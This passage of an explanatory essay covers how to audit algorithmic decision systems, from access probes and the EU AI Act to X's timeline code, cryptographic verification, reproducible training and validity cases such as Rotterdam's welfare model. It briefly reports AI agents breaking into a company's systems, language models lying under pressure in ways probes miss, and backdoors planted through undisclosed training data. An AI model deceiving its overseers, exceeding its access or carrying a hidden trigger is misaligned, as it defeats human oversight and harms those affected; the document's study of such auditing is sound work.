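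In one task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average outputs for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this task, and the size of the difference varied among them. In another task, the probe had to detect a dishonest developer who answered the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. The last task used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to tell whether a language model was lying.

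For the two detection tasks, the study reports the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest case above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Task | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe | Effect of more access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap between groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
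| Detect substituted answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | Score rises by about 0.19 |
| Detect lies | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less |

The result for the gap between groups supports O'Neil. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who wants to measure it more precisely mainly needs more outputs. Liu and Yang's result for clinical networks also supports O'Neil, because the AI auditor did equally well with and without the weights.

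The results of the substitution task support Casper and colleagues' argument. Probes given only the yes-or-no decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries they had, because a plausible decision does not reveal which input produced it. The results of query-based audits are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the operator passes on the model's real answers, although Cen and Alur had described the match as guaranteed.

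For lie detection, a probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. For Mistral, one of the four models, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could negotiate with auditors to offer more queries instead.

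The high scores apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model is instructed to deceive. On other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. When models lied by changing their usual answer under pressure, the probes failed completely on two models, and access to more hidden layers made detection worse. The probes had probably learned signs of the instruction as well as signs of lying.

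These experiments tested access to hidden activity, which is less than an auditor gets from full disclosure. They did not test access to weights or training data. Other auditing methods might also outperform the probes with the same resources. The study therefore gives better evidence that the value of access depends on the question than it does about how much access a particular audit needs.

Some investigators do not get the minimum that Cen and Alur recommend. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

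### When can EU authorities demand source code?

The European Union's AI Act makes access to source code a last resort, after testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, national market surveillance authorities can get documentation and the training, validation and testing data for a high-risk system when they need them for their work. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. To get the source code, an authority must make a reasoned request. The code must also be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

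This power has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements it is meant to check. Under the current timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The official text of the amendment on EUR-Lex gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Until the requirements apply, an authority will find it hard to argue that it needs the code to check compliance with them.

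Many older systems may remain exempt from the new requirements for longer. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

Giving an authority the code only after its tests have failed to settle the matter suits a case like the power-grid study, in which tests revealed a fault and the code helped to locate it. It fits Casper and colleagues' argument less well, because the authority cannot use the code to choose better tests at the start.

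A bigger difficulty is that Article 74 mentions source code but not parameters, which other EU rules treat separately. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7* page, the bodies that certify some high-risk systems can access trained models, including their relevant parameters, once other reasonable means have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code and model weights as separate items the Commission may request. A national authority with only a learned model's source code would still lack the model's decision logic, and rerunning the code on the training data might produce a model that decides differently.

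## Is the disclosed system the one that makes the decisions?

An auditor who has a model's code and weights can study how that model decides. To draw conclusions about the decisions people receive, the auditor must also know that the operator runs the same model, with the same settings, on the inputs it says it uses. Published files seldom establish this. They are often incomplete or out of date, and outsiders usually cannot see what runs on the operator's servers.

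The social network X is a well-documented example. Since 2023 it has repeatedly published code for the system that chooses posts for its "For You" timeline, although no law required it to. At the first release, Elon Musk said that anyone interested could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

### Tracing X's timeline backwards

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines of code. One person would need more than 30 years to read it at ten lines an hour, the speed that TrueAllele's co-founder assumed in the New Jersey murder case.

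Bekavac and Mayer instead started with the code that assembles the timeline and worked backwards. They listed the components that X had described as live or recently changed, and kept only those that the running pipeline could reach. They then traced each signal a component uses to its origin, which was either somewhere in the release or outside it. They used Claude to help find definitions and follow references between files, and checked its findings against the code themselves. Each component went into one of four classes:

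| Class | What the release contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers the scores of posts by people the viewer does not follow |
| Interface only | A call to a model or service outside the release | The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
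| Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes to viewers |

To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer trace a single reply from an author who pays for a blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow. The program first gathers posts from about 35 sources, but settings outside the code determine which sources are active. Fixed rules, which anyone can check, then remove the reply if it is too old, a duplicate or already seen by the viewer.

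Next, the program fetches information about the reply from external services, including the author's checkmark status and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. It sends this to Navi, a ranking model that X has not released. Navi predicts the probabilities of 15 reactions, such as a like or a reply, and the program adds them up:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅,

where each p is a probability and each w is the weight X gives to that reaction. The release lists 30 such weights for its ranking models, all with a default of zero. With those defaults every post would score zero, so X must set the real values somewhere else. The program then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves 56.25 per cent of the original score, unless X has changed those factors too. Four optional filters can still remove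 the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violent. Nothing in the release defines "spam".

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places across the system where running code depends on something X has not released. The missing parts include both ranking models, Grok's prompts, the 30 weights and the switches that determine which components run. Together they make up most of what decides which posts people see.

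An auditor can no longer tell from X's code how the paid blue checkmark affects a post's score. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from authors with a checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers are gone, and checkmark status is now one of Navi's inputs, so it could raise a post's score, lower it or do almost nothing. An auditor with query access to Navi could find out by scoring the same posts with the checkmark on and off.

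### Code that no longer runs

A release can also include code that the live system does not run. X's repository, for example, still contained three pipelines from 2023 that the 2025 timeline does not use. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the release does not define, including settings for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who searched for suspicious names would find those filters and might report that X suppresses its competitors. Bekavac and Mayer say their own audit would have produced similar findings if they had not checked which code the current pipeline can reach.

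That check follows only the pipelines described as active in the release, and X may deploy others. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has received only two substantive updates since its first release.

### What X has published since

In January 2026 X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository, x-algorithm, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes a May update that added a script to run the model from end to end. But Roberg's *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* reports that the code around the model did not compile. The code referred to more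 than sixty named values, such as the weight of a like, in a missing file.

The release of 13 August 2026 expanded the codebase 10- to 15-fold and added the weights for different reactions, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. An X executive said people could run parts of the system, such as the ranker, outside the company.

The weights affect what an auditor can learn. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the published weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0. Suppose a like is worth 1 point, and the model predicts a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply for one post, and chances of 4 and 2 per cent for another. With these same predictions, the second post wins by 0.31 to 0.235 under the old reply weight, but the first wins by 0.15 to 0.14 under the new one.

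The newer release fills one of the largest gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found, if X uses the weights it publishes, but other gaps remain. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of what the August release omits, lists the trained weights of the live ranking model, now called Phoenix, and the prompts for Grox, a component that classifies posts. X had also replaced several cutoffs for the severity of harmful content with the placeholder 9.99. An auditor therefore has Phoenix's architecture but not its decision logic, and the published ranker may not produce the same scores as X's own servers. The counts of 13 gaps and 36 leftover references come from the older repository and may not apply to the rewritten code.

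The published values also keep changing. Mick, a user who reads each release with Claude's help, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December, in four steps. The same release contained a rule that gives posts that fish for replies no points for those replies, but the last switch for that rule is not in the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on.

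In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches what runs on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Reviewers would need access to the servers, because a repository doesn't show what a company has deployed.

### Everything around the model

Even at a simple lender, a decision can change while the model stays the same. In the seven-rule loan network, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 30, and the lender refuses her because it approves only scores above 35. If her debt record fails to load and the program that prepares the inputs enters zero, she scores 50 and gets the loan. She would also get it if a manager lowered the threshold to 25. An auditor who had only the 13 parameters could not discover either change.

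Systems built on language models have many more such parts. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists, among others, the prompt, input and output filters, and retrieval, which looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. An operator can update those documents without changing the model. Operators also often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. The weights in use then differ from the ones the developer published, even if the model keeps the same name.

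Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical system from 48 open-source projects. Including the projects' dependencies, it contained 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Most of those lines don't affect any given decision, but an auditor can't tell in advance which ones will.

An operator that uses another company's model may not know when the model changes. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent within three months. Users had no public list of changes and could not go back to the earlier version.

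An operator can record the exact inputs, output and settings for each decision, along with the versions of the model, prompt and retrieved documents. An auditor can then check past decisions by rerunning a random sample.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

Rerunning a model can give a different output from the one on record even if the operator has changed nothing. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the output can depend slightly on the order of the additions.

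The order in which the software adds numbers can also depend on how busy the server is. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split its sums differently for a batch of 5 than for a batch of 50. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large Qwen language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model was set to always choose the highest-scoring next token, which removed deliberate randomness, but it still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 responses were the same.

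Most language models also choose tokens partly at random, which is called sampling. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …),

where T is a setting called the temperature. With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the better one has a probability of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. An auditor who wants to repeat an answer needs the temperature and the random numbers as well as the weights. X's timeline has a related problem, because Grok labels each post once and the system stores the label. Asking Grok again could produce a different label, so Bekavac and Mayer want auditors to have access to the stored ones.

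In a language model's answer, one different token can change everything after it. The auditor can compare the scores used to choose each token instead of the final text and allow for small differences, but then a slightly altered model might pass too.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length, usually 256 bits, computed from a file of any size. It can show whether the file has changed. Changing one parameter out of a trillion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so an auditor can check that the model file the operator hands over in June is the one it registered in January. But the operator could still run a different file on its servers and write the registered file's hash in its records.

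A commitment uses a hash to fix a secret without revealing it. The operator publishes

c = H(m, r),

where H is the hash function, m is the secret (a model, for instance) and r is a long random number. Later the operator can reveal m and r, and anyone can recompute c. It cannot substitute another m, because the hash would not match. The random number stops outsiders from guessing: if m were one of only 1,000 possible values, they could otherwise hash all 1,000 and see which one fitted.

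Kroll and colleagues give the example of the United States' diversity visa lottery, which chooses at random who may apply for a green card. Publishing the lottery's code would not show that a draw was fair. Even if the code picked winners at random, officials could run it repeatedly until a friend won, then announce only that draw.

Commitments prevent this. Before the draw, the officials commit to the program, the list of entrants and a secret number, say 412 (a real lottery would use much longer numbers). Someone then generates another number in public, for example by rolling dice, and gets 731. The program adds the two and keeps the last three digits, 143, as the seed for its random choices. The officials cannot steer the seed because they fixed 412 before the dice were rolled, and the people rolling the dice cannot steer it because they do not know 412. A given seed always leads to the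 same winners, so an oversight body can later open the commitments and repeat the draw.

### Proving which model ran

An operator that wants to keep its model secret can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In this case, the proof shows that the model the operator committed to gives a particular output for a particular input.

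To make such a proof, the operator first expresses the model's whole calculation as equations. Additions and multiplications are already in the right form, but the "max" in a ReLU unit needs a trick. For a unit with total t and output h = max(0, t), the operator adds a helper number s and requires

h = t + s,  h × s = 0,  h ≥ 0,  s ≥ 0.

In the loan network's first unit, an income of 40 and a debt of 10 give t = 10, so h is 10 and s is 0. With a debt of 20, t is −10, so h is 0 and s is 10. If the operator claimed an output h of 5 when t is 10, s would have to be −5, which would violate the last condition.

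Checking all these equations one by one would take the verifier as long as running the model and would reveal the parameters, so many proof systems combine them into a polynomial equation that holds everywhere only if every original equation holds. The verifier tests it at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree on at most d points, so if d is a million and the point is one of 2²⁵⁴ numbers, the chance that a false proof passes is below 10⁻⁷⁰. The operator commits to its numbers before it learns the point, and adds random terms to hide them.

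Checking such a proof is quick, but making one takes far more computation than running the model. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang described zkLLM, which could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. That delay might be acceptable for a loan decision but not for every chatbot reply. Ling-2.6-1T has 77 times as many parameters, while a run of a credit model with a few hundred parameters is much easier to prove. Proof systems usually use whole numbers, so the proof covers a rounded version of the model, and the operator has to use that version for its decisions too.

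The proof covers only what the equations contain. If they leave out the program that prepares the inputs, the proof will still be valid when that program wrongly records a debt as zero. Applicants also need a way to confirm that the proof uses their own input and that the lender uses the same model for everyone else.

A valid proof also doesn't mean that the model is good. Rotterdam could have attached a proof to every risk score, and each would have shown that the city's model produced that score. The proofs would have been valid even though the training records included only 52 people under 27.

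### A training run that anyone can replay

None of these methods shows where the weights came from. An auditor can't confirm their origin by retraining the model on the developer's published data and code either, because even an exact repeat of the training will produce slightly different weights. Training adds up many small corrections, and different hardware rounds them differently. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the differences carry forward. The auditor then can't tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from data the developer didn't disclose. A few undisclosed data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

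In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this excuse by training a 1.61-billion-parameter language model so that every step gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order and rounds multiplications the same way on every chip, and it calculates each random number directly from a seed and a position. The order of the training text is also fixed, however many processors share the work.

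The training took 80,957 steps on 48 high-end processors. The researchers published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a full copy of the model every 100 steps. An auditor can rerun the calculation from any of those copies on a single ordinary machine and compare the resulting hash with the published one. If the developer had added undisclosed text to a step the auditor reran, the hashes would differ.

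At the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on a machine with eight of the processors, one processor would need about 2.4 years to replay the whole training run. They propose that many auditors check different steps. Together, the auditors would have to check nearly every step, because if one step were falsified, a random check of 3,000 steps would have less than a 4 per cent chance of including it. The auditors also rely on calculation software from Gensyn, the company that trained the model.

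Making training exactly reproducible made it about five times slower than with standard software, and almost seven times slower with the hashing included. The team could therefore train on only a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Developers of frontier models are unlikely to accept such a handicap voluntarily, but a fivefold increase in training costs might be trivial for a small model that decides about benefits or loans.

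An auditor who has replayed the steps knows exactly which text the model learned from, two thirds of it general web pages. The auditor still has to examine and test the model to find out what it learned from those pages, including any prejudices.

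## If the logic were fully understood, would the decisions be shown to be valid?

Understanding a model completely would not show that its decisions are valid. Validity also depends on what the training labels recorded, which people the records cover and what the operator does with the output. An auditor therefore has to check sources outside the model, such as medical files, investigation reports or repayment records. However, an auditor can sometimes tell from the logic alone that a system is unlawful or broken.

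### What the score is supposed to measure

Creditworthiness, health need and fraud risk are what social scientists call constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so developers predict something they can count instead, such as missed payments. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct its designers intended.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to models that inform decisions about people. It argues that a model's fairness is hard to judge until someone has established that the model predicts what people think it predicts. It describes three kinds of mismatch that can make a model invalid.

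Target misalignment is a gap between what people want to predict and what the model learned to predict. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the available records show arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model can predict arrests well and still be bad at predicting crime.

Population misalignment means the people in the data differ from the people the model will be used to assess. For example, a lender has repayment data only for the applicants it approved. Coston and colleagues cite research on consumer lending in which disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants.

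Attribute misalignment occurs when a model's inputs have no plausible connection, even an indirect one, to the outcome it predicts. Coston and colleagues give the example of models said to predict criminality from photographs of faces.

A decision can also change the outcome that the model predicts. When someone reports a family to a child welfare hotline, the agency wants to know what will happen to the child if it does nothing. If past investigations led to help that worked, the families who received it appear in the records as low-risk. A model trained on those records may recommend against investigating similar families. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses causal diagrams to examine how such intervention effects combine with measurement error and selection bias.

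To find these problems, Coston and colleagues suggest that developers imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future. For the hotline, developers might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They compare that question with what the data contain, which may only be whether somebody reported the family again. People report some families again when nothing is wrong, and fail to report others whose children are in danger. For the same underlying risk, they are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour, and someone reading the model's parameters would see none of this.

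### A health score that predicted cost well and need badly

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, many hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. It drew on the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records.

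The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted what each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups:

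E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

where R is the score, Y is an outcome in the following year, and E stands for the average. With cost as the outcome, this was roughly true. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

Equal scores did not indicate equal health for Black and white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

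Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but next year the white patient's care will cost $10,000 and the Black patient's $8,200. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the white patient higher. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including problems with transport, competing demands from work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

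An auditor who had only the formula could have confirmed that it excluded race and worked out how each diagnosis affected the predicted cost. The training code would also have revealed that the target was cost. That might have made the auditor suspicious, although cost is a reasonable thing to predict for a programme that aims partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used it to judge ten leading algorithms. To find out that people with equally high scores were not equally sick, someone had to compare the scores with health records, because the formula contains no information about how sick people with a given score turned out to be.

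Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, to predict different targets. Among the highest-scoring 3 per cent of patients, 14.1 per cent were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent were Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The cost model was better at finding expensive patients, but not by a huge margin. Its top group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, compared with 12.1 per cent for the chronic-conditions model. According to the trade publication HealthExec, retraining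 the original algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 per cent.

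### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for discriminant validity, which is one part of construct validity. A model has discriminant validity if it predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts an outcome it isn't meant to predict. For instance, a tool for diagnosing depression should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety, which often occurs alongside depression.

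The test needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. One common choice is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 0.8 then has a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The model passes if the data provide strong evidence that

average loss for the wrong outcome > average loss for the intended outcome.

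The tester recalibrates the predictions for each outcome before comparing the losses, so that a difference does not arise merely because one outcome is more common. If the intended outcome is hard to observe, the tester can use several reasonable stand-ins, and the model must predict each of them better than it predicts the wrong outcome.

Coston tried the test on university admissions and established that the model predicted the intended outcomes better than it predicted applicants' gender, but could not establish the same for race. The result for race is inconclusive because the test, which guards against passing a bad model, may fail to pass a good one. An auditor can run the test with query access and a suitable set of records, and would still need the records even with access to the weights.

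### What Rotterdam's files could not show

Rotterdam's welfare model shows how much investigators can learn from a model, its code and its training inputs. Lighthouse Reports, working with WIRED, could follow any case through the model's 500 trees and measure the effect of changing any of its 315 inputs. The inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as comments on a person's appearance, and about 20 measures of language. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as when everyone had good Dutch.

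The journalists also changed many inputs at once. They turned all the people in one copy of the data into migrant mothers and all the people in another into single Dutch men. The model flagged the migrant mothers more than five times as often. To avoid creating impossible people, such as parents with no children, the journalists had to find more than 130 rules about how the inputs depended on one another.

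Rotterdam withheld the fraud labels, so none of this could show how often flagged people had broken the rules. The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. Random investigations found violations in about 21 per cent of cases. If the city's figure refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would have raised this to about 32 per cent, and about two thirds of investigations would still have found none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

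The labels would have helped, though a "yes fraud" label covered accidental violations as well as deliberate ones. Coston describes the same flaw in a British model for detecting welfare fraud, whose developers counted any inaccurate claim as fraud.

The way Rotterdam chose people for investigation also affected what the model could learn. Some training cases came from random checks, and others from anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the training cases were labelled "yes fraud", more than twice the rate in random checks.

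Suppose 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women break the rules. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It also investigates 1,000 women after tips that prove correct 40 per cent of the time, and finds 400. A model trained on these records will learn that women are twice as risky as men. Its parameters will summarise the records accurately, and an auditor who reads them will find a clear but false rule about women. If the city then uses the model to choose whom to investigate, it will find more violations among women and may add them to the next year's training data.

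The best check would compare the scores with the results of random investigations. Rotterdam had done some, but the journalists did not know which people in the data had been investigated at random.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, was supposed to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts, and dropped some inputs after a council that represents welfare recipients objected.

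Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model that adds up separate effects of its inputs. It used only 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and it left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not an input.

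Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model that show why a test for bias also depends on the choice of question:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What share of applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
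| Of those it flags, what share need no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The rows can conflict because the two groups have different proportions of applications labelled as deserving investigation. The figures imply about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. That difference may reflect how officials labelled the cases, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

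Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It retrained the model with new weights on past cases. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. On the earlier applications, the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and the model became less fair to parents, a group the city had not examined.

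In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city stopped the pilot that November.

Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people, so the threshold was probably too low. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance, since the pilot was small once the applications were divided into groups. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. The officials could already read the model, but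 they had not learned from reading it how it would perform on new applicants.

The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. A fair judgment of Smart Check has to compare it with the caseworkers' decisions. The public description of the system, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, omits the pilot's results. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists better judgment than a staff member among its advantages.

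### Many models can fit the same records

Even with good labels and a representative population, the training data rarely determine a single model. Suppose that every borrower in a lender's records repaid a tenth of their debt each year. Let D be the debt and r the yearly repayment, both in thousands, and consider three models:

score = 50 − D

score = 50 − 10r

score = 50 + D − 20r

Since r was always D/10, all three models give every past borrower the same score, so comparing them with the lender's records cannot distinguish them. Suppose someone applies with a debt of 20 and a longer loan, on which she repays only 1 a year. The models give her scores of 30, 40 and 50. If the lender approves scores above 35, it would reject her using the first model and approve her using either of the others.

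The last model is especially misleading to read. An auditor would correctly report that it gives a higher score for more debt if repayments stay the same. But this doesn't mean that more debt makes people more likely to repay. The lender has never seen two borrowers with the same repayments and different debts, so its records contain no evidence on the question.

Exact ties like this are rare, but the general problem is common. If a model has 30 yes-or-no inputs, 10,000 past applicants cover almost none of the possible cases. The number of different approval rules that agree on all those applicants has more than 320 million digits. Which rule training produces can depend on the learning method and the random numbers it starts from.

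Equally accurate models can also treat many individuals differently. Two models that are each correct for 90 per cent of applicants can disagree on up to 20 per cent of them. Coston and colleagues call agreement between models inter-method reliability, and give the example of two independently trained models that predict loan defaults. An auditor with the code and training data can retrain the model several times and list the applicants whose decisions change. Those applicants' outcomes depend partly on which model the lender happened to train.

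A model can still be useful for prediction despite these problems. All three loan models would work equally well as long as every new borrower repaid a tenth of the debt each year. Problems arise when circumstances change or when someone treats the model's logic as advice. For example, a customer who read the third formula might take on more debt to improve her score.

### What bank regulators expect

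Banks have long checked models that they cannot assume are right. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides the evidence for a model into three parts.

**Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. Reviewers should examine the theory behind a model where that is practical. Where it is not, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models.

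**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 5 per cent of 2,000 borrowers, or 100, will default, and 160 do. If defaults were independent, the number would typically vary by about 10 by chance, so the model was almost certainly too optimistic for these borrowers. The bank would still have to find out why, because a recession could produce the same result.

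**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Amsterdam's pilot shows why even a model that performed well on earlier cases needs monitoring.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough authority to get changes made. It warns that a sound and accurate model can still be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. When a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still learn about the model's design and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

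This is a better way to establish validity than disclosure alone, but it has gaps. The guidance defines model risk in terms of financial harm, and a bank may lose little by refusing people who would have repaid. Its outcomes analysis also can't include those people. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the guidance is not enforceable and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

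### Why the logic still matters

An auditor can find some faults in the logic without any data on outcomes. If the law forbids a decision-maker from using a characteristic, and the auditor finds that it is an input that affects the score, the auditor doesn't need to know whether it improves the predictions. This is why Rotterdam's language variables were a serious legal problem. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights had found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam later accepted that its Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

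The files also revealed a fault in the variable that stored each recipient's language as a number, with codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, and the city admitted that it did not know what this meant. People with that code were over-represented in the high-risk group, although nobody could justify using a code of unknown meaning to predict risk.

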